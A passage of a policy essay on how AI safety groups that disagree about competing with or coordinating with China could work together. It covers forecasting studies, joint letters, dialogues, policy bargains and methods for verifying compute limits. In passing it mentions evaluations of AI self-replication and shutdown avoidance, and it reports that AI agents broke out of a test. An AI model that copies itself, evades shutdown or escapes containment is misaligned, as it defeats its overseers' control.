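Each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Events before 2030 didn't explain much of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

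The two groups differed much more about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments and their expectation that the world would change slowly.

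The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which is at least a partial demonstration, though escaping from a test is easier for agents than surviving a determined attempt to shut them down. It would be easy to ask the same 22 people for new forecasts.

A study of China's behaviour might do better, because governments sign agreements, break promises and block products within months. It could do worse if the real dispute is about values. It would also need a different way of choosing and paying participants. Open Philanthropy funded the institute's study, and Open Philanthropy staff recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. Some people would regard Open Philanthropy as a party to the dispute about China.

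Some evidence from other fields suggests the effort is worthwhile. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent. Yet 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. The sample is biased in the method's favour, since nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

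In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) used the method on a question about as touchy as China policy: whether conservatives, extremists or neither are especially slow to change their beliefs when they see evidence. They registered their plans in advance and ran two studies with 6,181 participants in total. They found that the answer depends on the question, a result included in the title of an earlier version of the paper. Safety groups should expect similar results, since a joint study is more likely to find that China keeps certain kinds of promises than that one side was completely right.

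### Listing what both sides accept

People who can't resolve a disagreement can still write down what they agree on. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In July, some of these authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop at CSET and were surprised to find none.

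In November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had brought the two teams together and written the first draft, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. It has 11 points, including several that could go straight into a policy brief. The authors agree that:

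- alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- AI systems shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- companies should have to be open about their safety measures, with independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers
- governments need their own experts to follow the industry
- rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

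The piece also states where the two sides differ on each point. For example, Kokotajlo's side thinks alignment is essential because other ways of controlling AI will fail as systems become superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those other methods can do more to control AI. Both teams still argue in public. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of its opponents' theses, and the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains why a "middle ground" between the two sides is hard to find.

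Nobody has written an equivalent document on China. Writing one would be a good first project for two groups that have never worked together, because it requires a trusted drafter and a few weeks but no experiment. The drafter should have each side state its position within every point, as Carlini's group did, or the list will leave out what a policymaker needs to know.

### Three statements and their wording

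A joint statement involves far more people and says much less. AI scientists or company staff have played a leading role in three prominent ones.

| | Risk statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Make reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
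| Who signed | Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | More than 50,000 people, from both ends of American politics | 1,134 company employees at its launch, 1,324 by 2 August |
| Notable absences | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | The heads of the leading AI companies | Chinese companies, among the leading names |
| Effect so far | Governments began discussing extinction risk openly | No prohibition | Backing from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no slowdown |
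| Left open | What anyone should do | How to enforce a ban on a country that refuses it | When to slow down, and whether China must do so too |

The risk statement is 22 words long and proposes no policy, so people from both camps could sign it. Britain announced the Bletchley summit about a week after it appeared, though the statement can't have been the only reason. The superintelligence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the work of a bipartisan coalition, made a specific demand. It drew broad public support, but the company leaders who had signed the risk statement didn't sign it.

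*Pacing the Frontier* falls between these two. It points out that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the letter was easy to sign because it asked for preparation instead of immediate action, said "pace" where others had said "pause", and didn't spell out the worst dangers.

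The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that signatories published beside their names, some of which express doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Publishing such comments is useful because it lets people sign without pretending to agree on everything.

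The same letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also united people who openly disagreed about China. That July, Anthropic had not signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the two letters, notes that Amodei had responded to the industry letter by warning of authoritarian governments with better models than America's. Amodei then signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier* and that Sam Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials. A company is likely to accept wording it helped shape, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of a changed position than it appears.

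News reports sometimes broaden a narrowly worded statement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the signatories had asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described them as urging the government to slow the pace. That description made it appear that someone like Sawyer had called for a policy he doubted.

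The letter also leaves its signatories without agreement on who would decide to slow down, whether the US would keep its lead, or what would happen to open-weight models. The organisers of a future letter could list a few next steps, such as inspections of large data centres or a waiting period before a new model does AI research, and ask each signatory which ones they support. They would get fewer impressive headlines but would learn how much support each step has.

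### A report that no government can veto

Statements show who agrees, but officials also need to know what the evidence is. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report for this purpose. About 100 independent experts write it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominate a panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers have the final say on the content. The report describes disagreements among experts and gaps in the evidence, and makes no policy recommendations.

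Governments have much more power over the UN climate panel's summaries than over Bengio's report, because they approve the summaries line by line. This gives each government a reason to accept the result, but also a chance to weaken it. Bengio's procedure avoids the bargaining, but a government that dislikes the text can refuse to back it. In 2026 the US declined to back the final version of the second edition after commenting on earlier drafts, while China remained a supporter.

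American researchers helped write the report, and the current administration's refusal to endorse it didn't change the text. But a leadership-first group trying to persuade that administration gains little by citing the report. The group could cite the underlying studies instead, or ask CAISI, the government's own testing centre, to assess them.

Safety groups could copy the procedure on a small scale. Two groups that jointly review the evidence on chip controls could let independent writers decide the text and each take a page at the end for objections. A group that disputed a finding could not block it, but would not have to pretend to accept it.

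### Talks between unofficial experts

Chinese experts' views matter a great deal in this argument, but most people having it rarely hear them directly. Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, are one way to hear them. The best known in AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. The group proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024. It later met in Venice, where it called for states to prepare together for AI emergencies and fund verification research, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

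Participants in some dialogues publish nothing. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva the previous year. Privacy lets participants say things they couldn't say in a communiqué, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the talks achieved anything.

The Singapore Consensus came from a more open process. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also looked for topics on which rivals would gain by sharing results, as competing airlines gain by sharing safety information. The document takes no position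 on whether anyone should slow down, which is probably why it could attract people who disagree on that question.

Nobody has shown that these talks changed either government's policy. The exchange of testing methods that Scott Bessent described in November resembles part of the Singapore agenda, but officials could have thought of it themselves. The participants can't commit their governments, and Chinese scientists may not be free to criticise theirs. But Yao and some other Chinese participants have contact with officials, so their ideas can reach the Chinese government.

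Organisers could do more to help with the American dispute by inviting both camps. If a Chinese scientist avoids a question about inspections, a supporter of US leadership and a supporter of a treaty will both hear the response, so they will at least be arguing about the same answer, though they may interpret it differently.

### Rules for organisations that keep disagreeing

Groups in Washington also need ways to deal with each other between conferences. The political scientists Paul Sabatier, who helped develop the idea of the devil shift, and Hank Jenkins-Smith studied when rival policy coalitions learn from each other. They expected more learning in a forum that is prestigious enough for experts on both sides to attend, and where professional norms decide what counts as good evidence. They also expected more learning when the conflict is moderate and the question is measurable. Counting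 smuggled chips fits these conditions much better than guessing the intentions of China's leaders.

They also described policy brokers, people who care more about keeping a conflict manageable than about either side winning. Sabatier and Christopher Weible later recommended a neutral chair, money from more than one coalition, and enough time for people to build trust. They suggested that talks go better when both sides find the existing situation unacceptable. Safety groups partly meet that condition, since both camps lose when Congress passes nothing.

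A set of rules for eight or ten organisations might look like this:

- Staff meet privately once a month and record disagreements without having to resolve them.
- A group sends public criticism to its target five working days before publication. The target can correct errors but can't stop publication.
- Coalition letters have a short common text and separate annexes, and members sign only the annexes they support.
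- At least three funders pay for shared work, none gives more than 40%, and the groups publish the amounts.

Advance notice also reduces the chance that one group's mistake commits everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* analyses cases in which several well-meaning people can each act alone. Suppose five groups have copies of a draft treaty, publishing it now would do harm, and each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking publication would help. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten groups, it is 65%.

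Giving every member a veto would only reverse the problem. If publication would help and each of the five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one group blocks it 41% of the time. This is a good reason to require groups to consult each other but leave each free to act afterwards. The paper also notes that sufficiently rational people can correct for the curse without talking to each other. For example, a group about to publish alone can ask why the other four, which have the same draft, haven't published it.

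### The nuclear freeze and the arms control groups

American peace and arms control groups had a similar disagreement in the 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, circulated a short proposal for both the US and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups built a national campaign around it. The proposal didn't require either country to disarm alone, and it was simple enough to put on a ballot.

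Many arms control specialists in Washington thought the proposed nuclear freeze was too simple. They had spent years on negotiated limits such as the SALT II treaty, which the Senate hadn't ratified, and they doubted that anyone could verify a halt to all production. Some preferred to oppose particular weapons, above all the new MX missile. But the freeze campaign grew too large to ignore. As many as a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982, and by the end of that year voters in nine states had approved freeze measures.

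The broad wording then caused trouble in Congress. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after adding a condition that would let the freeze lapse if reductions didn't follow. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX missile. Members could support both because the resolution didn't bind the government to anything. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

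The specialists' narrower campaigns did better at producing binding limits. In 1985 Congress capped the MX at 50 missiles, half the number Ronald Reagan wanted, and stopped tests of an anti-satellite weapon against objects in space. Lobbyists from arms control and peace groups had met regularly in Washington, as the Monday Lobby, to agree who would lobby which members of Congress while keeping their organisations and demands separate. The freeze campaign had shown those members that voters cared. It is hard to say how many votes came from that pressure and how many from doubts about the weapons themselves.

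Both sides of today's argument can cite what happened next in their favor. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, has argued that the protests helped bring the Reagan administration into talks on long-range weapons in 1982. Reagan's admirers say that his military build-up pressured the Soviet Union into an agreement, while many historians give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev. The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles is consistent with all three explanations.

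Safety groups could most usefully copy a smaller episode. Reagan's officials said that a ban on nuclear tests couldn't be verified. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, and American scientists set them up that summer. The project didn't settle every technical question about verification, but it let a private group test part of the argument about Soviet intentions, and it showed that Moscow would allow American monitors on its territory.

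The comparison with AI is imperfect because governments owned the missiles, while companies own most of the frontier models, and some of those companies now fund or staff the safety groups.

### A six-month study of whether China would keep an agreement

To test their main factual disagreement, a leadership-first group and a coordination-first group could ask whether, if the US and China capped the size of training runs in 2027, with inspectors in the largest data centres, China would keep to the cap for two years. They would have to define "keep to". A reasonable definition would allow for a company that cheats, provided the Chinese government stops it and tells the US within 60 days of finding out.

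**Members.** Each camp names four people. The eight then choose two China specialists and an arbiter acceptable to everyone. Two junior researchers do the analysis, because Isch and colleagues heard that people with less invested in a theory can help settle disputes. Chinese experts give evidence but don't make forecasts, because predicting publicly that Beijing will cheat could be dangerous for them. If the ten members each spend 80 hours, as the sceptics in the forecasting study did, the project needs 800 hours of their time.

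In the first month, each side nominates half of a common reading list, and neither can remove the other's choices. The coordination-first members might start with *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), which reports that Xi Jinping sent Andrew Yao a letter praising his work in June 2024 and raised AI risk at a Central Committee meeting the next month. It also names Yin Hejun, the science minister, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, as influential opponents of restraint. The leadership-first members would point out that all this concerns what people say, and would add China's suspension of nuclear talks and the trade in smuggled chips to the list.

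China's record on past agreements should count for more. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, rose unexpectedly, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down and the emissions fell. This suggests that companies may cheat and that outside monitoring can get the government to act. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China wouldn't hack to steal commercial secrets. Researchers saw less of this hacking for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. That case is a warning about promises that are hard to check.

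Members write down their forecasts privately in the second month and again in the sixth. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A member might put 30% of the weight on China keeping the deal and 40% on its breaking it, and leave 30% uncommitted. The chance of compliance then lies between 30% and 60%, a range that shows how uncertain the member is, which a single estimate of "about 45%" would not.

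In the months between, members look for cruxes that will resolve soon. Suppose they choose whether Beijing will let foreign experts inspect one large data centre by the end of 2027. These numbers are invented:

| | Leadership-first median | Coordination-first median | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China keeps the deal | 15% | 55% | 40 points |
| Chance of the inspection | 20% | 40% | |
| China keeps the deal, if it allows the inspection | 47% | 70% | 23 points |
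| China keeps the deal, if it refuses | 7% | 45% | 38 points |

If the true chance of an inspection is 30%, halfway between the two estimates, the expected gap afterwards is 0.3 × 23 + 0.7 × 38, or 33.5 points. Resolving this crux would remove about 16% of the disagreement on average, three times as much as the crux about METR did in the study of AI risk. The groups would then have good reason to lobby together for a trial inspection, whatever result each expects.

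The forecasts also imply different policies. In the earlier illustrative game, a country should race if it thinks its rival's chance of racing is above one third, or above one half if inspections give early warning. The optimists in this study put the chance of China breaking the deal at 45%, so by those thresholds even they should want the US to accept the deal only with inspections. The pessimists put it at 85%, so they should want the US to refuse the deal with or without inspections.

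**Publication.** Before anyone makes a forecast, all members and funders sign an agreement to publish within 30 days of the project's end, whatever the result. The arbiter writes the summary. Each camp gets the same number of pages for its own conclusions, and the report includes every forecast, the original question and the reasons anyone gave for leaving. Funders see the report at the same time as the public. The project has failed if a camp disowns the question after seeing the evidence, or if members forecast one thing privately and keep telling Congress another, but not just because the gap is still 35 points.

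### False consensus and silenced critics

Critics worry that such arrangements create artificial agreement, because the people who join tend to be moderate, know each other and share funders. Campos and Schiff cite a description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", shaped by a few organisations and one influential online forum. Two camps from the same culture can agree and both be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

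Publishing dissent helps with disagreements people already have, but it doesn't expose an assumption they all share. A joint project should therefore include at least one qualified person from outside the field, such as a trade negotiator or a specialist in the Chinese bureaucracy. Its members should also prefer forecasts that events can prove wrong. The mistake about the Olympiad is easy to see only because the participants had committed to dates.

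The other worry is that friendly meetings make people reluctant to criticise a partner, especially one with more money or better access to officials. If a small treaty group gives Anthropic five days' notice of a criticism, one of the group's funders may call before Anthropic points out any factual error. The rule should say that notice goes only to the organisation criticised, and that contacting the critic's funders breaks the agreement. Employees reporting wrongdoing and groups responding to an emergency shouldn't have to give notice.

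Some critics will still refuse to join because they think meeting with a company that is building superintelligence makes it look respectable. They may be right, and the movement needs people who are independent of the companies. Members can send these critics the same drafts and publish replies to their objections without requiring them to join.

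## Choosing policies that both sides can support

Some policies are worth having whether or not the US should try to stay ahead of China. Groups that disagree about that question can find these policies by judging each one twice. First they assume, as the leadership-first view holds, that China would race or cheat whatever the US did, and that a US lead would give developers time to make AI safe. Then they assume, as the coordination-first view holds, that nobody could make AI safe during a race, and that China would keep a verifiable agreement.

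If a policy helps under both assumptions, the groups support it together. If it helps under one and does little harm under the other, they bargain over it. If it helps under one and does serious harm under the other, they argue about it in public and don't expect to agree.

### Sorting ten policies

| Policy | If the leadership-first view is right | If the coordination-first view is right | What to do |
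| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security of model weights | Stops China from stealing the lead | Stops dangerous models from spreading | Support |
| Outside testing | Finds flaws before a rival uses them | Shows when limits are necessary | Support |
| Incident reporting | Warns US companies and agencies early | Gives governments facts to share | Support |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes careless security | Exposes broken agreements | Support |
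| Research on verification | Helps find smuggled chips and secret projects | Makes an agreement possible | Support |
| Chip location checks | Make smuggling harder | Help if they cover both countries, and may add to distrust if they cover only China | Bargain over who is checked |
| Export controls | Slow China down | May slow one racer, but give China a reason to hide chips | Bargain over when they end |
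| Conditional pause | Costs little if China verifiably stops too | Slows the race | Bargain over the conditions |
| Government-led AGI project | Might widen the lead or provoke an attack | Speeds up the race | Disagree openly |
| Treaty banning superintelligence | Gives up the lead to a rival that may cheat | Removes the main danger | Disagree openly |

Organisations on both sides already back several of the policies at the top. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which covers incident reports and whistleblowers, and the Future of Life Institute asked the White House for measures on the same two issues. The institute also supported SB 1047, the California testing bill, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants a federal law that requires independent testing.

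The two sides also disagree less about chips than they seem to. IAPS published a proposal for checking chip locations in 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty drafted for MIRI, would also have governments track chips. It includes export controls, but these would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement, which China would help lead. The two proposals suggest a bargain in which the US keeps its controls on China until China accepts inspections, then sells chips to the sites that inspectors can visit.

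Even people who want the US to compete disagree about a government-led AGI project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they expected rivals to respond with hostile measures. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) call dialogue wise but a treaty with binding limits foolish. They think authoritarian governments would cheat, and that no company or government would give inspectors enough access to detect it. Neither McBride nor Thierer writes for a safety-focused group, but many leadership-first groups have the same doubts.

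A bargain can be worth making even if each side dislikes half of it. Suppose chip location checks are worth 3 to a leadership-first group and −1 to a coordination-first group, while preparations for a conditional pause are worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. Each group would oppose one of the measures on its own, but the pair is worth 2 to both. If Congress passes only one, one group ends up worse off, so the groups should ask Congress to put both in the same bill or to make each take effect only when the other does.

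Neither column covers the case where China would cheat and nobody can control superintelligence. A group that believes both should add a third column. The first five policies would probably still pass, but a treaty would be worth having only if inspectors could catch cheating early.

### What verification has to show

Verification research deserves the most joint effort because a treaty depends on it, and a government that only wants an advantage can use it too. The same methods can find smuggled chips or reveal a rival's secret project. They might also help American companies sell more chips abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the US could check how foreign buyers used their chips, it could relax export bans on whole countries without giving up its security aims.

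Their study, which RAND released as a working paper before peer review, covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A country or company would declare its large data centres and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to check four things:

- the declared work is what the chips actually did
- that work followed the rules
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work
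- there are no hidden data centres.

A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation on each of the first three checks but only a 20% chance on the last, a careful cheat will build a hidden data centre and face about a 20% chance of being caught, even if tests for declared models improve.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

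Counting new chips is fairly practical because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every declared chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly moves 1% of them, or 10,000, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The chips would need identifiers that are hard to forge, so that the country couldn't substitute other chips for the missing ones.

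Chips that companies bought before the count began are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the untraced chips but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. This puts a very high upper limit, roughly a million chips, on the size of a hidden project.

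To find those chips, inspectors would first look for the buildings that house them. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s could look like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

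Those results are for data centres that nobody tried to hide. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They base the 10-megawatt figure on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit for a single training run. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each of three proposed limits, assuming that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

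| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | About 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

MIRI's draft sets the 10²⁴ limit, and two other proposals, one of them by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and his co-authors, set the 10²⁷ limit. A stricter limit is harder to enforce. Satellites might miss a well-hidden site with 10,000 chips, which could break MIRI's limit in three days but would need eight years to break the looser one.

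The looser limit also allows much more powerful models, so that argument for it isn't decisive. A single run slightly over 10²⁴ operations would probably produce a model far weaker than today's best. To gain much, a cheat would have to go well beyond that limit or make many runs, which would give inspectors more time. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Any limit would have to be lowered over the years, and each reduction would make enforcement harder.

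### Checking what the chips computed

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips were used for, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. One way is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves regular snapshots of a model during training and declares the data and code that produced them. Inspectors choose a few stretches of training at random, rerun them on chips that both sides trust, and check whether they get roughly the same result. Power meters in the data centre show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done there.

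A cheat could try to fabricate a training record that passes the reruns, or hide a small job within the meters' margin of error. Devices that record the data passing between chips would make both harder. But the best versions would require new hardware beside the chips, and they can't read encrypted traffic without a key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, which is to record the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could test a declaration against that record, but it wouldn't help them find a hidden site.

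The chips could also produce the evidence themselves. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data used to build each model. Confidential Computing lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. This partly answers McBride and Thierer's objection about access, because inspectors could receive only a pass or fail result.

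Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Low-tech methods are closer to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres, factories and chip stores as "currently deployable". But it cites earlier research that found the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests, were not yet feasible. Inspections also require many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

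Whistleblowers can expose any kind of violation, and large projects have many people who could become one. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If AI does most of the research and only 30 people know, that chance falls to 26%. A government would also pick loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

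| Method | How ready it is | How to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips from the factory | Practical for new chips, with a large gap for old ones | Divert chips in transit, or use ones nobody registered |
| Satellite images and power records | Good above about 10 megawatts if nobody hides the site | Build underground or split the work among small sites |
| Reruns and power meters | Technical problems remain | Fake a training record, or hide work in the margin of error |
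| Devices that record traffic | Best versions need new hardware | Encrypt the traffic |
| Security features in chips | Limited versions exist, probably hackable | Break the security, or tamper with the chip's design |
| Inspections | Ready now | Use hidden rooms, or move chips between visits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready with little preparation | Use a small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | In use now | Counterintelligence |

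A government that signed an agreement next year would have to rely mainly on chip counts, inspections, whistleblowers and spies to check compliance. Baker and colleagues describe a plausible fix for every problem they found with the technical methods, but nobody has built most of those fixes or tried to defeat them.

Safety groups could pay for a contest to test whether inspectors can detect a forbidden training run. One team would get a cluster of 1,000 rented chips and try to hide the run among ordinary jobs. A second team would try to catch it with power meters, reruns of jobs and interviews. The groups would agree beforehand on what counts as catching it and publish the detection rate. If the hiding team usually won, coordination-first groups would know that a treaty needed better tools. If it usually lost, leadership-first groups would have less reason to say that nobody can verify a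 slowdown. The contest wouldn't test whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. That would need a separate trial with the owners of small, unmarked sites.

### Three plans that combine strength and restraint

Two groups that agree on all this still have to decide what verification should be used for. Three plans go further than a list of policies, and each would require both sides to give something up.

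| | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Amodei's plan (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What holds back a dangerous project | The threat of sabotage | A ban with inspections | Limits among democracies, then wider ones if governments can verify them |
| What leadership-first groups give up | Any attempt at sole control of superintelligence | The US lead | Full speed, and secrecy from evaluators |
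| What coordination-first groups give up | A negotiated limit | An equal voice for most countries | A ban, and an equal position for China |
| Main weakness | A mistaken attack could start a war | No government is ready to sign | China gains little by joining |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their system of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would respond with spying, then covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The US would also make more of its own chips, protect model weights and track where chips go. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that a race in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control would amount to "global Russian roulette".

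To support this plan, a leadership-first group has to accept that China may sabotage American projects too, which rules out Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of winning decisively and then setting terms. A coordination-first group has to accept a peace that rests on threats, with no agreed threshold for when either side will attack.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. That threshold is far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues had in mind, and it would bring many universities and small companies under inspection. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make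 cheating easier to hide.

Scher and colleagues admit that this would end the US lead, forgo some useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still favor it because they think racing is worse. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, they estimate that another country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years, so their agreement would need nearly every country to join.

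A council that starts with only the US and China would run the draft agreement. This would disappoint coordination-first groups that hoped for equal treatment of all countries. The draft would also disappoint anyone who wanted to avoid force, because members could disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence. It resembles *Superintelligence Strategy* on this point, except that governments would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, and inspectors would give them better evidence before they acted.

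Leadership-first groups would give up the least under Amodei's plan, since the democracies would slow down together and keep their chip controls on China. Coordination-first groups would get a slowdown but would have to support measures meant to keep China behind. China would have little reason to join on those terms unless it feared losing control of its own systems or the US offered it something, such as chips for monitored sites.

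A foundation or policy group doesn't have to choose among the three approaches yet, because all of them require better knowledge of where chips are and what they are used for. Deterrence requires it so that states don't attack the wrong building, a ban requires it to detect violations, and Amodei's slowdown could include China only as far as others could verify its compliance. But an attacker could also use a list of data centres made for inspectors to choose targets. The US and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and Baker and colleagues think governments could manage this one too.

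### Keeping a shared project to its purpose

A government can undermine a successful joint project by using its results for something a partner never agreed to. The UN weapons inspections in Iraq are one example. In January 1999, American officials admitted that the US had used the inspections as cover for spying on Iraq. The inspectors had left the previous month, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq didn't let UN inspectors back until late 2002. The spying wasn't the only reason Iraq kept them out, but it supported Iraq's claim that the inspectors worked for Washington.

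Chip tracking has already caused similar suspicion. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. That July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied this. If China comes to see every location check as an American weapon, it will have a reason to reject the same technology in a treaty. A coordination-first group that lobbied for the checks as a step towards verification would then have helped make verification harder.

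Coordination-first groups can also act in bad faith. They might support a testing law as a way to find dangerous flaws, then press regulators to set a pass mark that no new model could meet. A leadership-first partner would fairly call that a ban it hadn't agreed to.

Before two groups lobby for chip location checks together, they could ask for these terms:

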